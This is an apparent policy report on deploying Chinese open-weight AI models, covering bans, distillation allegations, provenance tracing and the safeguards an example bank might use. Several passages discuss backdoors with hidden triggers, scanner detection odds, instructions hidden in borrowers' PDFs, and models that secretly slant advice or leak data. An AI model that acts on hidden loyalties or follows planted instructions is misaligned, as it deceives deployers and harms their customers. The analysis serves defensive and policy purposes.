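Catal and colleagues provide the best measurements of models favouring their own providers' products, and these involve American companies as well as Alibaba. A hijacking test or a list of Chinese political questions would not reveal this bias.

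*Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes a more even-handed approach to political slant. It adds DeepSeek to a benchmark of language models' foreign-policy choices and advises national security organisations to keep testing the models they use against their own objectives. A bank could likewise keep testing its models against its lending policy, whatever country they come from.

### Distillation and the origin of flaws

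A test can find a flaw in a Chinese model without showing that a Chinese company caused it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai trained their models on the outputs of American ones. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

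Some of the agencies' claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for a few days in June and then again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in a late stage of training, but it had very little time.

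Other evidence suggests, but does not prove, that some open-weight models were distilled from competitors' models. Mahmood (2026), testifying to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, noted that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. Distillation would explain that, but so might training on the many ChatGPT conversations posted online. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment.

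If the allegations are broadly true, a Chinese model could have picked up an American model's tendencies, just as models distilled from R1 picked up its political censorship. So if the bank found that Kimi K3 kept recommending one American company's database, that preference might have come from the American model without Moonshot intending it.

The agencies also advise American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect someone is copying a model, so that the copier gains less. This advice isn't evidence that any company has done so. If one did, the altered answers could become training data for a Chinese open-weight model, which an American bank might later download. The American AI company would have caused the flaw deliberately but without targeting the bank, and the company that released the model wouldn't know about it. A scan for triggers might well miss the flaw, since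 a general loss of quality doesn't need a trigger.

The same advice could affect customers of closed American models. The agencies tell companies to watch for signs of copying, including new accounts that immediately use as much as they can and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns". The bank would show similar signs if it opened an account and began sending a billion tokens of loan files a month. If the provider mistook this for copying, the bank might receive subtly worse summaries and no error message. Before signing, the bank could ask whether the provider ever alters answers this way. It could also send the same set of already checked files through the service every month and look for a drop in accuracy.

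## Restrictions based on a model's country of origin

American law doesn't stop a private bank from running a Chinese open-weight model. The federal government and several states have barred DeepSeek from their own systems, and two House committees want to extend the federal ban to other Chinese models and to parts of the private sector. Supporters of such rules argue that nobody can test a model well enough to trust it, so the government should consider who made it. Opponents reply that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

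### The homeland security order

The broadest ban so far is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the procurement law that the Pentagon also used to exclude Anthropic. Under the act, a council of federal agencies recommends action against a supplier. The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence can then issue an order for the systems they oversee. Compliance is mandatory, according to CISA (2025), the cybersecurity agency within DHS.

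Most accounts date the order to 24 July 2026, although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the secretary's letter to 26 June. DHS published the order on 20 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to ask for exceptions. If the July date is right, that period ended four weeks before publication.

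Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products and any third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) notes that this can include an outside vendor's software that doesn't carry the DeepSeek name. The wording doesn't depend on where the model runs, so it appears to cover weights on an agency's own server as well as the app. It is less clear whether the wording covers an American company's model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

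DHS's reasons mostly concern data. It cites DeepSeek's servers in China, the Chinese government's legal access to them, and the sensitive information that federal employees might type into a prompt. The order also bans copies that run on an agency's own machines and send nothing out, although these risks don't apply to them. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. One practical advantage of banning every copy is that an agency doesn't have to find out how each of its offices runs the model.

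The law firm Wiley explains in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that federal contractors whose civilian contracts contain the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products or used them to perform the contract. They have three business days to report any they find. Federal regulations in the eCFR don't require other private organisations to remove anything.

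### Other bans on government use

The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek without publishing reasons. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the civilian order is broader because it covers products that other companies built with DeepSeek's technology.

Earlier bans were narrower. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking access to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia soon did the same. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes New York's ban as covering the DeepSeek app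 on state-managed devices and networks. That might not stop a state agency from using DeepSeek's R1 through an American cloud host.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 because they feared leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The block covered DeepSeek's online service, so it doesn't affect a South Korean bank that runs the weights itself.

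### Proposals in Congress

The House committees' report of November 2026 would go much further. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak lists its proposals on the use of Chinese models:

- ban them from federal systems and from work on federal contracts
- remove them from sensitive functions within critical infrastructure
- stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants

Congress has enacted none of these. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the Select Committee on China, has also introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. He says it would keep all AI models made by foreign adversaries out of federal systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). It wouldn't apply to a private bank's own systems.

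The critical infrastructure proposal might apply to financial services, which the US government counts as critical infrastructure, along with hospitals, energy and water. Its scope would depend largely on which functions the law defined as sensitive. It would be more likely to cover a coding assistant that works on payment software than a model that summarises loan files for a loan officer.

### The Commerce Department's powers

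The Entity List is a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to any company on it, and the Commerce Department usually denies it. A government committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but the department held off to avoid raising tensions with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

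Listing a Chinese AI lab does not seem to stop Americans from downloading its models, because the list only restricts what Americans send to the company. Z.ai is already on the list, yet US government testers downloaded its GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports, however, that listing Chinese AI labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license".

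A listing could still cause legal problems for a deployer that deals with the provider. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that how a company interacts with a Chinese model can create a risk of violating export controls. For example, if the bank's programmers sent Z.ai a technical fix, they might need a licence.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba. The law behind that list only requires the Pentagon to publish it (DLA Piper, 2026), though other laws attach consequences for defence procurement. The bank can use Qwen despite the listing.

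Commerce's most direct power comes from a 2019 executive order that lets it prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software, but didn't penalise customers who kept using their copies. A similar order against a Chinese AI provider could apply to downloaded weights.

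The White House has considered several restrictions on Chinese models. In 2025 it discussed an order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the debate. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that the administration considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected. The administration then defended open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

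| Measure | Provider's app or service | Weights on the user's own machines | Derivative under another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order (civilian agencies and their contractors) | Yes | Yes, on its wording | Yes, if somebody developed it with DeepSeek's technology |
| Department of War and intelligence orders | Yes | Probably | Less broadly than the DHS order |
| New York's ban (state devices and networks) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
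| South Korean ministries' blocks | Yes | No | No |
| House proposals (not law) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the final wording |
| Entity List | Restricts what Americans send to the provider | Doesn't ban downloads by itself | Doesn't ban use by itself |

### The case for a rule based on origin

The argument for restricting models by country of origin has four premises: a government can compel a provider in its country to act, the provider could hide the resulting harm in a model, testing can't rule that out, and removing the model later is expensive.

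There is good evidence that the Chinese government has power over Chinese companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the Communist Party as collapsing the boundaries between the state, the military and private business, and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. DHS points to laws that give Chinese security agencies wide access to companies' systems. But a law that lets officials demand data from a server doesn't establish that they have ordered anyone to retrain a model. Supporters of a ban rely on what the government could do, which may be enough for a decision about critical systems.

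Experiments with planted backdoors support the premise about concealment. An essay in War on the Rocks goes further, calling hidden backdoors a well-established feature of today's open-weight models. It cites the security company Protect AI, which had found 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. But such scans look largely for dangerous code in a model's files rather than hidden behaviour in its weights. The count also isn't evidence about Chinese providers, because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face.

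The premise about testing is the best supported of the four, but it is true of every provider's models. Tom Uren, a cybersecurity analyst who writes for the national security site Lawfare, made this objection to the House report, calling its account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy". He argued that any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect, and that organisations should account for this wherever a model was made. He noted that DoorDash already treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

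So only the premise about compulsion is specific to Chinese models. A supporter of the restrictions also has to believe that the Chinese government has more reason than other governments to use its power against the deployer. That is plausible if the deployer is an American defence agency, but less plausible if it is a bank that lends to small businesses.

### The precedent of Huawei and ZTE

The premise about the cost of removal comes from telecommunications. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee says carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion "rip and replace" programme to remove it. The Homeland Security Committee sees the same pattern in Chinese drones from DJI, which police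 departments, farmers and power companies had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

Sharma (2026) makes a similar comparison on commercial grounds in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, arguing that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving away the weights, selling the products around them and profiting from the dependence that follows. This argument applies more to a customer that rents Alibaba's cloud than to a bank that runs Qwen on its own servers.

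Equipment and weights differ in ways that matter for removal. A carrier had to buy new radios and send crews to its towers, while the bank can delete a file in minutes. Its main expense would be choosing and testing a replacement. If it had kept the 1,000 loan files from its first trial, with the correct answers, it could give them to the new model. At five minutes to compare each answer and $60 an hour for an officer's time, the comparison would cost about $5,000:

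1,000 × (5 ÷ 60) × $60 = $5,000

The loan reviewer is relatively easy to replace because it does one self-contained job. DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace a model it had built into a larger system. A bank that had spent years adjusting its software to one model's behaviour would pay more to switch, for engineers' time rather than equipment.

Network equipment also depends on its manufacturer for repairs and software updates, and each update gives the manufacturer another chance to interfere. A downloaded model needs no connection to its provider, so the provider can interfere later only if the bank installs a new version.

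AI models are harder to find than telecommunications equipment. A carrier knows where its towers are, but the committee points out that a model can be built into other products under a new name without any disclosure of its origin. A replacement programme for AI would therefore spend less on removal than the one for telecommunications, but much more on finding what to remove.

### Whether origin predicts behaviour

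Opponents of a ban say that origin is a weak sign of how a model behaves. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies that a model's origin alone doesn't determine their risk, and that they should test the exact model and setup they plan to use. US government tests support this view, since GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's older models. A rule based on origin would treat these models alike and would ignore the American models that favour their own providers' cloud services.

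A supporter can reply that the rule is meant for concealed behaviour, which those tests didn't measure. If tests can't settle the matter, whatever the bank knew before testing counts for more, and that includes who made the model. The example of a scanner that catches 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones can make this precise. A clean result from that scanner reduces the odds of a backdoor by a factor of

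0.95 ÷ 0.20 = 4.75

A deployer who believes that a Chinese model is ten times as likely as an American one to contain a backdoor should still prefer an unscanned American model to a Chinese model with a clean scan. The scanned Chinese model is the better choice if the deployer believes the risk is only twice as high. If a careful attacker cuts the scanner's detection rate to 20%, a clean scan lowers the odds of a backdoor by a factor of only about 1.2, and even a small difference between countries would outweigh it.

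So a model's origin matters more as testing gets worse. But no one has publicly confirmed a backdoor planted by a provider in either country, so there is no data from which to estimate how much the risk differs between them. The same reasoning would apply to any provider with an unusually strong motive to plant one, such as an American company that competes with the deployer.

### Tracing derivatives

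A ban on Chinese models is hard to enforce because anybody can copy and rename the files. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban on downloadable weights nearly impossible to enforce. According to the National Law Review, about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face start from Alibaba's Qwen.

A ban would work better against companies that sign contracts and answer to auditors than against anonymous developers, because a federal contractor that conceals a DeepSeek product takes a legal risk. But an honest contractor can report only what it knows, and Cursor didn't tell its customers about Composer 2's Chinese base model. The House committees acknowledge this weakness and propose a standard for recording where models come from. A ban on derivatives would depend on that standard working first.

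A legislator would also have to decide how much Chinese influence makes a model Chinese. The rule could cover models that contain altered Chinese weights and exempt those that only learned from a Chinese model's answers. That would be easier to apply, but a model can pick up traits from such answers, as happened with R1's political censorship. A broader rule might cover American models trained partly on data written by Chinese models.

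### Domestic models and equal treatment

A ban on Chinese models would not stop outsiders or senior employees from compromising American ones. The supply chain law can be applied to American suppliers as well. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* describes how the Pentagon used the law against Anthropic.

Two articles on the legal site Just Security disagree about whether Chinese models need their own policy. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* supports one that combines testing with restrictions. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that all models, whatever their origin, pass the same safety tests before entering the market. Those tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, so a model could pass all of them and still favour its provider in loan reviews.

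It is reasonable to argue for treating domestic providers differently, even though their models can fail in the same ways, because an American court can order an American company to hand over its training records and prosecutors can charge its employees. Those powers may discourage someone from planting a hidden loyalty, although they are a stronger deterrent to a company's staff than to its government. They don't help the bank detect a hidden loyalty.

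### Lost capability and missing substitutes

American technology companies have focused on the drawbacks of a ban. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter urging the government to preserve access to models that companies can download and run independently. Nearly 200 start-ups warned that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed providers. Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls on capable models that people could misuse.

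Many of these companies have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia and Dell sell the machines that run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out such machines. Anthropic would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared, so its opposition to a blanket ban is more persuasive. However, the controls it prefers could still limit its strongest open competitors.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies disagrees. He told Smalley that China uses state policy and capital to eliminate competition. On this view, the savings are part of the danger because they would leave American firms dependent on Chinese suppliers and American developers without customers.

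The House committees propose removing Chinese models from sensitive work, even though they found no competitive American substitute. They want to build one through a national programme that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and a lawful way to train on the outputs of leading American models, with federal agencies as guaranteed customers. Uren thought this was the report's best idea, since attempts to hold back Chinese labs hadn't worked as hoped. The programme would take time, and if a ban came first, some firms would be left with worse or more expensive models in the meantime.

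The lack of a substitute is a serious objection to a general ban but a weaker one to a narrow ban, such as one covering only federal agencies, which can buy closed American models. The objection is strongest for a firm that needs a very capable model and can't send its data to anyone else. Firms outside the United States have few alternatives. The National Law Review describes France's Mistral as the only developer from a third country that observers consistently place near the frontier.

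### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the two Republican chairmen behind the House report, will therefore lose control of their committees in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then, including the No Adversarial AI Act, will have to be reintroduced.

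Bans on government use have support from both parties. New York's Democratic governor and Virginia's Republican governor banned DeepSeek from state devices in the same month, and members of both parties in Congress backed a bill to ban it from federal devices. The secretary could extend the DHS order to other Chinese providers without a new law by acting on another recommendation from the council.

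A ban on private use looks less likely in the near term. The White House has already backed away from one, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in July when American officials talked of sanctions. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. But the additions that Lau and colleagues report in November were seven companies from Southeast Asia, one of which officials suspected of smuggling chips.

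Democrats have so far said more about chip exports, safety incidents and government surveillance than about Chinese models. The year-end defence bill could include new technology restrictions, but the provisions that Lau and colleagues describe concern chips. State legislatures may act faster than Congress, and Democrats gained full control of six more states. The Chinese government could also use export controls to reduce the supply of new models before Washington decides.

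### What a ban would mean for the bank

The DHS order affects the imaginary bank only if it works for the federal government. Suppose it runs payment cards for a civilian agency under a contract with the relevant clause. It would have to ask whether anyone used a DeepSeek product in that work, including the programmers who maintain the card software and the companies that supply their tools. Its loan reviewer could probably stay, because it isn't used for the contract. If the House proposals became law, the bank would have to check for Kimi, Qwen and GLM too.

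A liability rule like the one the White House discussed in 2025 would affect the bank through its cloud host. Few hosts would want to guarantee the security of a model that nobody can fully test, so hosts might withdraw Chinese models or charge more for them. The bank could still run its own copy unless the rule also covered self-hosting.

A complete ban would cost the bank little for its loan files. Moving them from the cheapest Chinese service to the illustrative closed model would add $46,200 a year, plus the cost of testing. For the 300 programmers the difference would be about $2.9 million a year at the same prices:

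($252,000 − $9,450) × 12 ≈ $2.9 million

An adequate American open-weight model would make the increase much smaller. If the bank already ran its own servers, it could put the new model on them.

The bank should also plan for short notice. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models took effect the day it arrived, and the DHS order took effect months before its publication. A ban like the one on Kaspersky, which let existing customers keep their copies, would give the bank time to switch models. Because a ban on use would leave no such time, the bank would need a replacement it had already tested and a record of every product that contained the banned model.

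After the switch, the Chinese government could no longer influence the model through its provider. The bank would still have to test whether the American replacement follows instructions hidden in borrowers' PDFs, and count how often the coding assistant recommends its own provider's cloud.

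## Disclosure, testing and limits on use

Governments that don't want to ban Chinese models can pay for better tests, support alternatives or require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. A bank can itself limit the damage that any model could do. Such limits work even if nobody finds out whose interests the model serves, but they protect the bank's data and systems better than they protect its judgement.

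### Publishing the use of Chinese models

In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that its customer service assistant uses Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

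An Airbnb guest who read the notice would learn which country the model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it or whether the guest's messages stayed in the United States. The rule would not cover American models that favour their own providers. The government might have its own use of such models to disclose, since Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

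A public notice creates a security risk for a bank. A borrower who knows which open-weight model reads the loan files can download the same model and practise hiding instructions in a PDF until they work. The bank could avoid this by giving the information privately to its supervisor and business customers, but that would defeat the plan's purpose of embarrassing companies in public.

### The AI bill of materials

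An AI bill of materials lists the models, data and software in an AI product and where each came from. The House committees recommended creating one, along with a standard for identifying models' origins, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of such a list. These add to the contents of an ordinary software bill of materials, which also apply because AI systems are software. CyberMaterial's *CISA Releases AI SBOM Guidance* reports that companies should document models, datasets, software, providers, licences and dependencies. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act, which will be binding.

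Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, suggest a fuller record that would list the model the developer started from, any models that wrote training data or scored answers, and everyone who can still access or update the finished system. The last item would help a bank separate data risk from behaviour risk. For a self-hosted Qwen model, the record would list Alibaba as the source of the weights but not among those with continuing access.

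The list is most useful after somebody finds a flaw. If researchers discovered a backdoor in one version of Qwen, a bank with a complete list could find every affected product in minutes. Without one, it would have to ask each software supplier and wait for answers. But a complete list doesn't show that everything on it is harmless, and a provider that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose it there.

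### How a renamed model could escape

A developer can download Qwen, train it a little further, rename it and claim to have built it from scratch. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* notes that sites hosting models often don't verify such claims. An honest company that uses the renamed model would copy the false origin into its own bill of materials, and so would that company's customers.

Cisco released the kit as a free tool for checking such claims. It compares patterns in two models' weights that usually survive further training. Cisco tested it on 55 pairs of related models and 56 pairs of unrelated ones. It recognised 51 of the related pairs (93%), including every ordinary derivative that another organisation had renamed, and misjudged none of the unrelated pairs. The four pairs it missed involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four.

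These are Cisco's results for its own tool, and they don't cover a developer deliberately trying to defeat it. The tool's first database held about 150 base models, and a search can't find an ancestor that isn't in the database. The tool also needs the model's weights, so a bank couldn't use it on a coding model it only rents.

Comparing weights is less useful when a developer trains on another model's answers instead of reusing its weights. For example, a company could generate a million training examples with Qwen and train its own model on them. Under Cisco's definition, this doesn't by itself make the new model a descendant of Qwen, although the new model might pick up some of Qwen's behaviors.

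Chang and colleagues looked for traces of both kinds of influence in Nemotron, a family of models from the American company Nvidia. Of the 46 Nemotron models in the larger of their two catalogues, 27 started from Qwen's weights, 10 from Nvidia's own and 9 from Meta's Llama. For each Nemotron model, they found the 100 models in that catalogue that behaved most like it and counted how many were Qwen's.

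| Nemotron models that started from | Average share of Qwen models among the 100 most similar |
|---|---|
| Qwen's weights | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own weights | 20.4% |
| Llama's weights | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *14.9%* |

The models with Nvidia's own weights also resembled Qwen more than Qwen's share of the catalogue would predict. Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training data, which might explain the resemblance, but Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes. Results for individual models varied widely. At least one of the 27 models that started from Qwen's weights had no Qwen models among its 100 closest matches, and another had 54. A bank could use a close match as a reason to question a supplier, but not as proof of where the model came from.

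A company running one of the 27 could truthfully state in its website notice that it uses an American company's model. A disclosure rule would therefore have to specify whether "Chinese" describes the publisher, the original weights or the source of the training data.

### Government tests

The House committees want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley. Unlike CAISI's reports so far, a systematic programme could run the same tests on every widely used open-weight model, including American and French ones. It could also test for hidden triggers and favouritism towards the provider's products.

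Taxpayers would pay for the tests, and every deployer could use the results. This is efficient for open-weight models because thousands of firms run identical files. A bank could skip the general tests if its copy's hash matched the tested model's. It would still need to test the model with its own prompts and loan files.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* discusses a common objection to government tests, that users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. A criminal may then run a quite different version from the one the government tested. That is a serious problem for preventing misuse, but it matters much less to the bank, which has no reason to sabotage its own copy.

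The government probably wouldn't compensate a bank that relied on a favourable result and later lost money. The result also wouldn't release the bank from its duties to its supervisor.

### Independent certification

A private laboratory could test models for a fee and issue certificates. On each certificate, an honest laboratory would identify the exact file by its hash, list the tests and give the date. It could not certify that the model had no hidden loyalty, because no known test can establish that.

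If the provider paid, the laboratory would have a reason to keep the provider happy, much as credit-rating agencies do when companies pay for ratings of their own bonds. If deployers paid, each would prefer to wait for another firm to buy the certificate. A regulator could reduce both problems by collecting a fee from all the firms and choosing the laboratory itself.

A laboratory could reasonably accept liability for doing its tests badly or misreporting the results. It would probably not accept liability for every loss from a backdoor, since one failure could affect all the banks that used the model. The certificate would therefore be worth less to a bank than a supplier's promise to cover its losses, and the bank would need to read the certificate's exclusions.

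### Shared testing by banks

Banks that use the same model could also pool their results. Suppose 20 banks each ran it on 10,000 of their own loan files and found no failures. They wouldn't have to show each other the files, only the results. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate across all 200,000 files would be

3 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0015%

At 50,000 files a month, that allows fewer than one failure a month per bank, compared with 15 for a bank that relied only on its own tests. Each bank would pay $600,000 to check its own files, while a bank working alone would pay $12 million to check all 200,000.

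Pooling works only if the banks use identical weights and similar prompts and make similar loans. It also wouldn't reveal a trigger aimed at one bank, such as the reference number of a broker who deals only with that bank. A shared laboratory could also keep its test questions secret so that providers couldn't train their models to pass.

Some industries already have organisations that could coordinate the work. WaterISAC, for example, passed the G7 list on to water utilities in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*. Members would have to agree in advance who is liable for a mistaken result. They should also take advice on competition law before jointly refusing to use a provider's model. Sharing the results and letting each bank decide for itself would probably carry less legal risk.

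### Federal purchasing terms

The American government already sets terms for the language models it buys, including those from American companies. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including a description of the model and an acceptable use policy.

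These terms are a poor check on loyalty to a provider. The order's rule on ideology doesn't cover commercial bias, such as a coding model that favors its provider's cloud. The order also concerns what developers do intentionally, and measurements of a model's output can't establish intent. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a bias acquired in training.

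Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* describes a March 2026 draft contract term from the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government. The term would require suppliers to use AI developed in the United States and would ban foreign components. Read literally, it would exclude the Nvidia models that started from Qwen's weights but allow an entirely American model that steered agencies towards its provider's products.

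A more useful term would require each provider to declare that it hadn't trained the model to secretly favour anyone's interests, and to disclose any favouritism it had found. The bank could put this in its contract with a closed provider. The declaration would make it easier to punish a provider that lied, although it wouldn't reveal the lie. For a downloaded model, a government would have to require the provider to publish the declaration with the weights, and an American court would have trouble enforcing that requirement against a company in China.

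### DoorDash's safeguards

A deployer can protect itself without knowing whether the provider is honest. According to Uren, DoorDash treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against their hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards.

The rule about formats matters because some older model file formats can run code as soon as they are opened. Treating the model's output as untrusted means having other software or a person check it before it affects anything important. For example, if the model proposes a refund, a separate program could check the amount before paying it.

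Companies routinely take similar precautions with software from unknown suppliers. The evidence that DoorDash's precautions work is limited because the account comes from the company itself. The committees didn't establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies, but the same could be true if the safeguards were poor.

A loyal model needs the same precautions. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* warns that an attacker who can supply a model's input can make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk entirely. Limiting a model's permissions also reduces the damage from hidden text in a borrower's PDF or from a simple mistake, so a bank's spending on those limits would not be wasted if the provider turned out to be honest.

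### Grading tasks by possible harm

In a July 2026 letter to DoorDash, the chairmen of the two House committees called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (the House Homeland Security Committee published the passage). One way to tailor them is to suppose that the model secretly works for a competitor or a hostile government, and to ask how much harm it could do before anybody noticed. The bank might grade its tasks like this:

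| Grade | Example | What a disloyal model could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Draft a staff notice from public information | Mislead a few readers | No customer data |
| Medium | Summarise loan files | Leak borrowers' finances or slant lending decisions | No internet access, and no power to change records |
| High | Suggest changes to payment software | Add a flaw that lets thieves move money | No passwords or live data, and human review of every change |
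| Very high | Install software or send payments without approval | Steal money before anybody can intervene | Don't give this task to a model |

The grade depends on the task, so an American closed model would face the same limits on permissions as Qwen. The grade should also reflect the combined effect of many small decisions. Slanting one loan summary may do little harm, but a model that reads 50,000 files a month could influence much of the bank's lending.

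A low grade can rise without anyone noticing. If an employee connects the notice-writing model to the bank's e-mail, the model gains access to customer data and a way to send it out. The bank should repeat the grading whenever anyone changes what a model can read or do.

### Why slanted advice is harder to contain

To steal data, a model needs a way to send it out. On a machine with no internet connection, it would have to hide the data in its output, and somebody would have to carry that output outside the bank. Sabotage also requires access, since a model can't delete a record it has no permission to change. The bank can remove most of these opportunities and still get its loan summaries.

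A model can slant its advice within the summary that the bank wants its officers to read. It can mention a borrower's late payment in the first sentence and a recent contract only at the end. Both statements may be true, and permission settings cannot distinguish fair emphasis from unfair emphasis.

A small slant can take months to detect statistically. Suppose a bank normally approves 70% of applications, but the model's summaries lower this to 65% for companies that compete with a favoured conglomerate. The bank would need about 1,400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the competitors sent 200 applications a month, collecting enough would take seven months. The bank would also have to know which companies to compare.

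A deployer can make slanted output harder to produce by giving the model less information. Software could replace borrowers' names, addresses and broker numbers with random codes before the model reads the files. A trigger that used a broker's number would not reach the model if the software found every copy of the number. The model might still recognise some competitors from their products or accounts.

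Asking the model for facts instead of opinions also helps. The model could copy a fixed list of figures with page numbers, a program could check that each figure appears on that page, and the bank could calculate the borrower's debt ratio with its own formula. This leaves less room for persuasive wording, though the model could still choose the wrong income figure when there are two.

Finally, the bank could run a second model and have officers examine the files on which the two disagree. If they disagreed on 2% of files and each took ten minutes to resolve, the work would cost about $10,000 a month:

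50,000 × 0.02 × (10 ÷ 60) × $60 = $10,000

That is more than twice the illustrative closed model's monthly bill. The second model should also have a different ancestry, since two models that learned from the same source might share its bias. A bill of materials would help the bank choose such a model.

### Public support for open models

Governments could give deployers more choice by supporting new open-weight models. American options already include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Uren notes that the House committees' proposed national programme could include a competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

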